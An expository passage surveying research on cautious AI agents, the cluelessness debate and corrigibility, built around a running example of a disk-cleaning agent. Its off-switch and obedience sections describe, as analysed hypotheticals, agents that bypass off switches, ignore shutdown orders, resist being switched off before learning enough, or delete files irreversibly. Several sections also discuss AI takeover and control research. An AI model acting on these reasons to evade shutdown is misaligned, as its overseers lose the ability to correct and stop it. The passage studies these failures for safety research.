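An operator could apply this rule to the disk agent by refusing any deletion request that does not list what the folder contains and who uses it. This would give an agent that values only gigabytes and hours a reason to find out what is in the folder and who uses it.

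### Planning for the worst plausible model

A more ambitious approach builds caution into how the agent evaluates every plan. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps many models of the world and judges each plan by the most pessimistic model it still finds plausible.

The agent starts with a probability for each model and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step, it takes models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a number β, which sets how pessimistic the agent is. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest.

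Suppose the disk agent has three models, and values run from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Folder is junk (90%) | Folder holds the only copy (6%) | Compression would corrupt the archive (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Compress the archive | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Clear the cache | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With β at 0.5, the agent considers only the most probable model and deletes the folder. With β at 0.95, it also considers a model in which the folder holds the only copy and deleting it is worth 0, so it compresses the archive. With β at 0.99, it considers all three models and clears the cache. An agent that maximised expected value would value deletion at about 0.89 and delete the folder.

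An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. The mentor chooses the next action if this value exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's best plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

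Suppose β is 0.99 and the agent thinks the mentor would achieve 0.9 by asking the colleague about the folder. The agent's own plan is worth 0.6 at worst. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 15% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and the agent does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, but heads earns twice as much, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

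### Events that have never happened

Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let w be the initial probability of a certain model, described below, for an event that has never happened. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β)/w.

For example, if w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the chance is at most 1%. The designers do not have to know what the event is or be able to recognise it.

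Suppose nobody has ever erased the nightly backups. The proof considers one of the agent's models that matches reality exactly until somebody erases them, and then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence gathered before then can't distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough to keep this model among the plausible ones, any plan that involves erasing the backups has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers something else or lets the mentor decide.

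The number w is the twin's initial probability, which may be extremely small. If w is one in a billion, β must be within a hundred-billionth of 1 to give the same 1% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which should make the true model and the twin much more probable. But the designers cannot calculate w for an event they have not thought of, and no β below 1 covers every event, because events that are more complicated to describe tend to have less probable twins.

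The theorem applies to good novelties as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever moved a folder to cheaper storage, that action also has a doomed twin, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will wait for the mentor to try it. Once the mentor has done so and the reward has not dropped to zero, the agent can rule out that twin. Ruling out twins this way also weakens the protection. If the operator once erased the backups safely while replacing the server, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't erase them when doing so would cause harm. It would still cover a narrower event, such as erasing them when no other copy exists, but only if that had never happened and its twin were probable enough.

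The result also depends on several assumptions. The agent's set of models has to include the true one, along with every other model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory. A program has to be able to check, within similar limits, whether the event has happened. The actual rewards must stay above some positive minimum, so the agent may predict a reward of zero but never receives one. The mentor must also not cause the catastrophe.

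The assumption that the agent's set of models includes the true one matters most here, because it means the agent is aware of everything relevant. The "unknown unknowns" in the title are unknown to the designers, but the agent has a model for each of them. Cohen and Hutter call the assumption harmless if the set contains every model that a computer could in principle approximate. But they acknowledge that an agent cannot do the calculations with a set that large. A practical version would have to use a smaller set, which might not include the twin that should have stopped the agent.

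They also prove only that the agent matches the mentor eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. No such limit is possible in general, because some environments contain traps that an agent can enter but not leave.

Worst-case planning may also help with missing objectives. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on the number they type at a keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would value that plan no more highly than if its reward depended on satisfaction, in which case the plan is presumably worth little. Similarly, if a pessimistic disk agent found it plausible that its reward depends on keeping experiment files for five years, it would not delete them to free up space. Cohen and Hutter present their version of this argument as informal and warn that it is not conclusive.

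### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and Hutter's agent compares values to decide whether to defer. Another approach is to ask for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar and act normally otherwise.

Some help of this kind is necessary if mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, with no way back from either. It can find out which is which only by opening one, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent consult a mentor, but they show that this is not enough in general, because the agent must either keep asking forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that the agent could learn if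 there were no danger.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that has to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. In each situation, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor what to do and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the algorithm has something to learn from.

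This works if advice from one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that reusing the mentor's action from a past situation changes the result by at most a constant times the distance between that situation and the current one. For instance, 3-millimetre and 3.1-millimetre spots on an X-ray usually need the same treatment.

They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero over a long enough period. The mentor starts from the same state as the agent but acts independently, so the shortfall includes everything the agent loses if it enters a bad state it can't leave.

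The agent may need a very long time to become self-sufficient. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, the limit after a million steps is about 3% if n is 1, but 53% if n is 10. With n at 10, lowering the limit to 1% would take about 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that starting with a set of recorded examples could help a great deal.

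The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. Two folders of the same size and age, with similar names, may look nearly identical to the disk agent although only one holds irreplaceable results. If the agent has safely deleted the other, it will not ask before deleting the one with the results. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a good description of the folders would place them far apart, but this works only if the description includes the feature that matters, which an unaware agent may lack. The method therefore protects an agent much less when a dangerous situation looks ordinary than when it looks strange.

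Experiments suggest that recognising unfamiliar situations is difficult even in a simple video game. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests by Trinh, Czempin and others in the game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level.

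The best methods were simple. One handed over control when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and another did so at random with a fixed chance at every step. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over.

Random handover works here because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer and gets more chances to hand over. At 1% per step, it has a 63% chance of handing over within a hundred steps. But this relies on the mistake being harmless, and the disk agent would delete the wrong folder in one step, probably before it handed over.

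### When nobody is available to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Liaw and Plaut consider the case where a mentor is busy or absent. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it can follow that policy or abstain, which always earns 0. If it abstains, it does not find out what would have happened.

The analysis assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose the policy earns 1 in a completely familiar situation, and its reward can drop by at most 2 for each unit of distance from there. Its reward is then at least 0 half a unit away, but could be as low as −9 five units away. The agent can therefore experiment at limited risk close to what it knows, and learn where the policy stops working, but it always abstains when it is too far away. The longer it expects to operate, the farther out it experiments, because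 it has more time to benefit from what it learns.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choices approaches zero if the situations it meets are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Gradual change is a strong assumption where a single command can destroy something. The agent also needs a safe way to abstain, and stopping in the fast lane isn't one for a self-driving car, so Sunstein's objection applies here too.

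Plaut recommends combining the two approaches, so that an agent asks for help and takes a safe fallback action until help arrives. He accepts that an agent with bad aims might avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training an agent to be uncertain about its objective, not as a way to catch one that is already working against its operators.

### Written instructions

The simplest way to make a language model cautious is to tell it to be cautious. Plaut describes a test by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), who gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers. They ran each task under three conditions: with the usual instructions, with a sentence allowing the model to quit at any time, and with a longer text explaining when it must quit. Another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

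| Added instruction | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The model may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The model must quit in certain situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The longer text told the model to quit if it needed more information to act safely, or if it could not "rule out negative consequences" of its possible next actions. Taken literally, this instruction is strong precaution with quitting as the secure plan. An agent that knows its model is incomplete can never rule out negative consequences, so it would quit every task. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models did not follow the instruction literally. But no prompt in the test urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may have come from the general reminder to be careful.

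Developers also write longer guidance and use it in training. *Claude’s Constitution* sets out Anthropic's "intentions for Claude’s values and behavior", though Anthropic warns that the model may not always live up to them. Anthropic says it generally prefers broad principles to specific rules, because rules can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations". It keeps firm rules, called "hard constraints", for some especially high-stakes behaviours.

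This preference has a drawback when an agent's model is incomplete. The disk agent's judgement depends on its table, and nothing in the table suggests that deleting the folder is dangerous. A fixed rule to copy every folder before deleting it would protect the results even though the agent saw no need for a copy. But Anthropic's worry about rules also applies. The disk is nearly full, so if the agent followed the rule mechanically and put the copy on the same disk, it could use up the remaining space and bring down the server.

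## Whether unforeseen outcomes make actions impossible to compare

The rules for caution assume that an agent whose model has gaps can still tell that some plans are safer or better than others. An agent that cares about everything its actions will ever cause may be unable to do this. The effects it has not thought of may matter more than the ones it has, and it may have no idea which option they would make better.

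Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, illustrates it with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish. Donations to the Against Malaria Foundation clearly do more good in the short run. But donations to either charity also have consequences far into the future, which are probably larger and unlikely to cancel out neatly.

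In the essay series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that, because of unawareness, anyone who cares impartially about all consequences has no justified preference between any two actions.

### The argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises:

1. **Normative.** To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, you need some reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb.
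2. **Conceptual.** If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no reason to expect your idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
3. **Empirical.** Our understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions, at least partly because of unawareness.

Suppose option A beats option B by 4 on foreseen effects, and let d be A's expected advantage on unforeseen effects. A's total advantage is then 4 + d. If the agent's evidence allows any d from −50 to 50, the total could be anywhere from −46 to 54, so the evidence doesn't determine which option is better. If d must lie between −1 and 1, the total is between 3 and 5, so A is better.

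d is already an average, so an agent that thinks the unforeseen effects are equally likely to favour A by 50 or B by 50 has a d of exactly 0 and prefers A. The problem arises only if the agent has no basis for choosing one set of probabilities over another.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, represents this with "unawareness-inclusive expected value", or UEV. The agent lists the hypotheses it is aware of and adds a catch-all. It divides each one into more specific versions and gives each version a value. It then collects all the probability distributions over these versions that fit its evidence, and calculates the option's expected value under each. If P is this set of distributions, the UEV of an option s is the set of results:

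UEV(s) = {EV_p(s) : p in P}.

One of DiGiovanni's hypotheses is that a misaligned AI takes over. The AI might keep everything, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. Suppose the agent values these outcomes at 0 and 10, and its evidence fits both an 80:20 split and a 20:80 split between them. The hypothesis has an expected value of 2 under the first split and 8 under the second.

A is better than B only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in P. This can hold even when their ranges overlap. For example, if A is worth 10 to 60 and B is worth 3 less than A under each distribution, A is better. But if A has a higher expected value under some distributions and a lower one under others, the two are incomparable. This is close to the maximality rule, which Andreas Mogensen had already used in *Maximal Cluelessness* to question the rankings of good causes made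 by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. DiGiovanni's background essay *Should you go with your best guess?* defends the underlying assumption that a rational agent need not have definite beliefs.

### How wide the range is

DiGiovanni applies this to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. In one estimate, the research lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points. It raises the probability that benevolent humans end up in charge by 1 point, that malevolent humans do by 0.1, and that anything else happens by 0.9. The value of the research is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the value of that future. The research has a value of +0.0058 if rule by benevolent humans is worth 2 and an AI takeover 0.7, but −0.0122 if rule by benevolent humans is worth only 0.2.

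| What the two estimates disagree about | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How good a future under benevolent humans would be | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Whether the research makes an AI takeover less or more likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Whether a prevented takeover leads to benevolent rule or mostly to something else | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni says that these inputs are "pulled out of thin air", because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But the table shows only what follows if the ranges are this wide. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, think no reasonable distribution makes work on AI risk nearly worthless.

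DiGiovanni has two reasons for expecting wide ranges. First, the hypotheses people have thought of may be a biased sample. Someone who likes to act may more readily think of ways an action could help, while a timid person may think of ways it could hurt. Second, even familiar hypotheses are vague, and dividing them into more specific ones removes only some of the vagueness. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 kinds of future, and each still contains possibilities nobody has imagined.

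### Cancelling out, intuition and track record

A common reply is that if we don't know which option the unforeseen effects favour, we should treat them as cancelling out. Then d is 0 and A is better by 4. A is still better if the effects don't cancel exactly, as long as d is above −4.

DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether unforeseen effects are good or bad on balance is no reason to assume they add up to zero. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, then realise that public sympathy could help misaligned AIs take over. This discovery should affect your view of what else you have missed, but it is unclear how much. A reader objected that if such discoveries are evidence about whether the remaining effects are good or bad, we should update on them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

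This answer is weaker if the agent has not yet discovered anything. Under the awareness reflection principle, an agent can expect each discovery to move its estimate and still set the estimate at zero now, as long as the expected movements average out to zero. But people who think about the far future have already made many such discoveries, so their estimates should have moved away from zero by now, and they can't say how far.

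Intuition might be able to compare actions when an explicit model cannot. Lewis, in a passage DiGiovanni quotes, argues that people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions have beaten chance, so similar guesses about which actions are better probably do too. DiGiovanni trusts intuition where people understand the mechanisms deeply and have succeeded consistently in similar situations. He thinks neither condition holds for judgments about the impartial good, and effective altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

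A slight edge over chance may not settle the comparison. If it adds 1 to A's advantage, the range of −46 to 54 becomes −45 to 55, which still includes zero.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares these worries to radical scepticism about the external world. If we had to give up every conclusion we could not prove to a determined doubter, we would have almost no beliefs left. The comparison is a good reason not to demand proof, but experience constantly tests our beliefs about tables and chairs, while it will never test most of our beliefs about the next million years.

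### Where the line falls

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people also lack precise models in everyday life but are not clueless there. DiGiovanni answers that our understanding is too coarse to compare actions when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In the numerical example, this happens once the range for d extends below −4. So the threshold has a principled definition, even if it's hard to tell which side of it a real decision is on.

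Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, explores this difficulty through a series of cases, presented as stations on a railway. At the first, you can refrain from pressing a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, an outcome most passengers consider bad. At the next, you can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity. Stopping it could backfire, since a humanity that survived the attempt might be better prepared for later dangers, but the AI is so likely to succeed that this risk hardly matters. The risk matters more if the attacker is weaker. At a much later station, you can try to persuade the US government to take nuclear war more seriously, but that might also make it more suspicious of Russia and quicker to retaliate. One passenger always gets off before the first realistic choice, but admits she doesn't know exactly where the border of Arbitraryland is.

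A vague boundary between comparable and incomparable actions does not refute DiGiovanni, who accepts that some actions might become comparable with much more evidence. But the empirical premise covers every pair of actions that people actually face, so a single realistic exception would refute the general conclusion. That exception might still not help anyone choose between careers.

### Other ways to compare options

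Under DiGiovanni's rule, a single distribution can make two options incomparable. If A is better than B by 50 under 99 distributions but worse by 1 under the hundredth, the rule doesn't rank them. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. A simple measure of this degree is the midpoint of A's range minus the midpoint of B's, divided by half the sum of the ranges' widths.

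Jesse Clifton, who worked with DiGiovanni on the argument, objects that adding the same background to both options can reverse the result. Vinding gives an example with four distributions, in which the background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1.

| Option | Value under each distribution | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
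| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

A leads by half a unit on the measure before the background is added and trails by half a unit afterwards. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the background changes what we should expect of the total. DiGiovanni worries instead that the ends of the ranges are too vague to use. For example, the midpoint of A's total advantage is 4 if d runs from −50 to 50, but −1 if d runs from −60 to 50.

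Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts DiGiovanni's way of comparing options but argues that it still rules some out. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim X is true, so your evidence allows any probability from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 people if X is true, save 100 if X is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble beats the sure option under every distribution. But you can also toss a fair coin to decide which gamble to take. If p is the probability of X, this saves

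0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

people on average, whatever p is. Tossing the coin is therefore better than saving one person for certain. More generally, under some technical conditions, if an action is not the best under any distribution, some random mixture of other actions beats it under all of them.

Thornley suggests avoiding such actions and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, but these are hard to identify. Thornley proposed comparing an action with close variants, such as a $5 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01, but, after a reader objected, conceded that this test does not work. Clifton adds that being best under one distribution is a weak reason to choose an action that may look terrible under another. Also, once the coin lands, you no longer have a reason to prefer the gamble it picked to the sure option.

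Thornley's essay won a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 entries and that none significantly changed the judges' minds. But the judges, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen, had all helped to develop the case for cluelessness.

### Leaving some effects out

Some critics reject the normative premise because it assumes impartiality means adding up the value of everything that might ever exist. Impartiality could instead mean giving equal weight to the interests of everyone who will exist. On that view, nobody is wronged if a vast population of happy people never comes into being, so an agent need not estimate how much good such a population would enjoy. But the agent still has to consider how badly off people in strange futures might be, so this reading removes only part of the uncertainty.

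Under bracketing, which Clifton defended in 2025, an agent sets aside the effects it cannot assess and decides based on the rest. In the numerical example, the agent would ignore d and choose A. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who accepts bracketing should arguably prioritize near-term causes.

He objects that the way an agent groups the effects it can assess seems arbitrary. A donor to the malaria charity might count only the lives it saves, or she might count only a small chance that her donation makes human extinction more likely. In the second case, bracketing would imply that she shouldn't donate.

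One way to make the division less arbitrary is to start from individuals. Suppose Ann would certainly lose 1 if the agent chose A over B. Under one distribution, Ben would gain 10 and Carol would lose 5. Under another, Ben would lose 5 and Carol would gain 10. In bottom-up bracketing, the agent considers each person separately. Whether A is better for Ben is unclear, and the same is true for Carol, so only Ann's loss counts and the agent chooses B. In top-down bracketing, the agent looks for the largest group with a clear total. The three together gain 4 under both distributions, so the agent chooses A.

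A pseudonymous essay that shared second prize defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. DiGiovanni found this somewhat persuasive but doubts that it would guide action. The malaria donation is good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we remain clueless about how to balance these effects.

### Goals of different reach

DiGiovanni limits the conclusion to impartial altruism and other "very far-reaching" values. An agent with a bounded task has a much better chance of keeping d small. With a backup, deletion beats compression by 20 in the disk agent's table. Unforeseen effects on the operator would reverse this only if they favoured compression by more than 20. The agent can learn from similar jobs whether that is likely, and can check the result while the backup still exists.

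The same deletion would be much harder to assess if the agent's goal also included every effect on everyone forever, because many more consequences would be relevant. For example, the freed space might let the company finish a product sooner, and nobody knows what that would lead to over centuries.

A bounded task can still be hard to assess if it is unfamiliar or its results take years to appear. A partial model ranks actions correctly only under the strict conditions described earlier. Narrowing the goal also does not prevent effects outside it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a capable agent may sacrifice whatever its objective omits. A narrow goal therefore makes most sense for an agent with limited powers.

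### Incomparability and inaction

An agent that cannot show that acting is better than doing nothing should not conclude that it should do nothing, because inaction has unforeseen effects too. Sunstein objected to the precautionary principle for the same reason, and DiGiovanni says explicitly that the argument does not favour inaction. If acting is not better than doing nothing, it doesn't follow that acting is worse or equally good, because the two may be incomparable.

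Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, plan C is worth between 1 and 2, and plan D is worth between −10 and 20. C beats doing nothing under every distribution, so the agent should rule out doing nothing. But D is incomparable with both, so the agent has no reason to choose C over D, even though only C is sure to improve on doing nothing in expectation. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would choose C because its worst case is better. That preference comes from an extra rule about caution, which does not follow from the argument from unawareness.

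Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, considers the pragmatic response that we may as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right, there is no good reason to choose one action over another. DiGiovanni answers that people have reasons to act besides the impartial good, and these can decide between actions when the impartial good cannot. If C and D are incomparable but D requires the agent to deceive its operator, the agent still has a reason to choose C.

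## Corrigibility when the agent's model leaves something out

An operator may notice a danger that the disk agent's table omits, but this helps only if the agent lets the operator stop it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason not to, because being switched off makes it less likely to reach that goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that the agent still has this reason even if it realises that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now.

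### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where an agent has a reason not to bypass its off switch. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but only she knows U. It can bypass the switch and act, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

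If she always chooses well, she lets the robot act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides alone has to go by its average estimate of U, so it gets max(E[U], 0). The gain from deference is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from deferring is never negative. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the robot in the bad case, so the gain is 4.8. The disk agent would likewise gain from asking its colleague about the folder, because the answer carries information.

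The result depends on her decision tracking U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.6. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for overseers who sometimes choose wrongly. If she chooses correctly with probability h, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6h − 4.8(1 − h). The robot should wait if h is above about 56%. If it were 95% sure that U was 10, it should wait only if h were above 94%.

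A confident agent has a reason to ignore a fallible overseer, and sometimes it is right to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Designers cannot make an agent safe just by making it doubt everything. More doubt than the evidence warrants strengthens the agent's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

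### Certainty and the catch-all

An agent that is certain U is 10 expects to get 10 whether it acts or waits for the overseer. It gains nothing by waiting, so it will act without asking if asking lowers the payoff by even 0.1, or if the overseer has a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake. The agent may be certain only because its model is closed, meaning that it treats its list of outcomes as complete. If every outcome on the list is worth 10, the agent sees none that an overseer could help it avoid.

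Now suppose the agent adds a catch-all outcome with probability 10% and utility −30, and the overseer would recognise the problem with probability r. Acting alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. Waiting is worth 9 − 3(1 − r) = 6 + 3r, so deferring gains 3r. If the overseer can't see the problem either, r is zero and the agent has no more reason to defer than before.

The overseer may also stop good actions. If this happens with probability q, it reduces the gain by 9q.

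| Chance that the overseer recognises the problem | Gain if q is 0 | Gain if q is 5% | Gain if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.05 | −0.3 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.95 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 2.55 | 1.2 |

The catch-all also affects how the agent interprets an order to stop. Suppose the overseer gives that order 80% of the time when there is a problem (r) and 5% of the time when there isn't (q). The order then raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. Carrying on is now worth 0.36 × 10 − 0.64 × 30 = −15.6, so the agent stops. It would do so for any initial probability above about 2%. Below that, it would conclude that the overseer had probably made a mistake. A closed agent always reaches that conclusion, however insistent the overseer is, because it has no catch-all.

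In this game U is the action's value to the person, so the 10% can also cover an objective that the agent's model leaves out. The disk agent might predict exactly what deletion will do and still allow that the operator may have some reason to object, such as a duty to keep the files. In that case, the order to stop would surprise the agent even though it had predicted the outcome.

### Orders the agent cannot explain

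An agent that tries to work out what its overseer wants can misread her orders if its model leaves out something she cares about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and may disobey it. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, while the robot estimates them from her orders and takes the action with the highest estimated value. She sometimes orders the wrong action, mostly when the options are close in value.

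If its list of features is right, the best robot of this kind does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person giving orders makes mistakes.

But Milli and colleagues also prove that such a robot will disobey any order, even the first, that no set of weights would make the best choice. If a first order would be best under some weights, whether the robot follows it depends on how it estimates the weights. A robot that picks the weights under which the order was most likely, with a cap on their size, will follow it. A robot that starts with prior probabilities for the weights might not, because they can outweigh the evidence of a single order.

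Suppose the disk agent considers only space and time, and three options would each free 50 gigabytes. Deleting the folder takes no time, moving it takes an hour, and compressing the archive takes two. The operator orders the move because it keeps every file ready to use. If the agent thinks the operator wants the job done quickly, deletion is best. If it thinks the operator wants the job to take a long time, compression is best, and if time doesn't matter, all three are equal. Moving the folder is never better than both alternatives, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and probably deletes the folder.

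The agent could make sense of the order if its list of features included "files stay ready to use." In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, probably because a longer list allows more explanations for any given order. These robots still achieved the best possible results in the end. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

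Another proposal lets a robot detect that it is missing features without knowing which ones. The robot begins by obeying every order for a fixed number of steps. For each order, it checks whether weights estimated from that order alone would have led it to take the same action. If this check fails too often, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this robot did better than the original robot when features were missing and equally well when none were.

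This is a practical form of awareness of unawareness, and it gives the agent a reason to defer. But it works only if the trial orders involve the missing feature. The disk agent would not learn from a hundred orders about cache files that it lacks the concept of an irreplaceable result.

### A faulty reward formula

Uncertainty about what people want protects an agent only from mistakes that its uncertainty covers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game in which an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer gets the sign wrong, and the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

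An agent with this error takes the risky action no matter what it is told or what it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so she has no strategy that makes the game worth playing.

An off switch does not help, because the faulty agent thinks carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so it ignores an order to shut down. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it takes the risky one, which makes the game worth 0.9 to her. But if the agent can find a path that avoids the point where the switch works, it takes it.

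A small catch-all could restore obedience in Carey's game. Suppose the agent gives a 2% probability to "my formula is wrong, and carrying on is worth −50". It thinks the person would certainly order a shutdown if the formula were wrong, and would order one by mistake 1% of the time if it were right. After a shutdown order, the probability that the formula is wrong rises to about 67%. Even if carrying on is worth 54 when the formula is right, its expected value is now about −16, so the agent shuts down.

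However, the programmers have to write the catch-all correctly too. If they got its sign wrong as well, the agent would treat a shutdown order as evidence that continuing is very valuable. Carey argues that the off switch exists for cases where everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the program being free of errors. Carey recommends adding a small separate module, simple enough to verify, that can override the agent, and giving the agent some incentive to keep it.

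Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' check would miss. Suppose the agent's model treats a better and a worse action as the same action, and the agent carries out the worse one whenever it chooses that action. During the trial period, the agent sees the person repeatedly order what looks like a single action, and believes it has predicted her perfectly. Afterwards it does the worse thing every time, so if the better action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

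### When the agent has learned all it can

Even in the original off-switch game, the robot's reason to defer may not last. It waits because the person knows U, but it might learn U another way, such as by studying her past decisions. It would then act if U was 10 and switch itself off if U was −12, which has the same expected value as waiting, 6. If waiting caused any delay, or if she might make a mistake, the robot would do better to decide alone. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

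Deciding alone can be better than waiting for the human even if the robot is imperfect. If the robot can predict the right decision 97% of the time and the human makes it 95% of the time, deciding alone is worth 5.68 and waiting is worth 5.46. A robot that expects to become this accurate may also resist being shut down before then so that it can reach that point.

Little is lost if the robot has learned what she really wants. The danger is that it has learned everything its model allows and the model is wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure how. It would willingly find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anybody who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to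 fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Like the coin agent, these agents learn from evidence, but every hypothesis they can consider is false.

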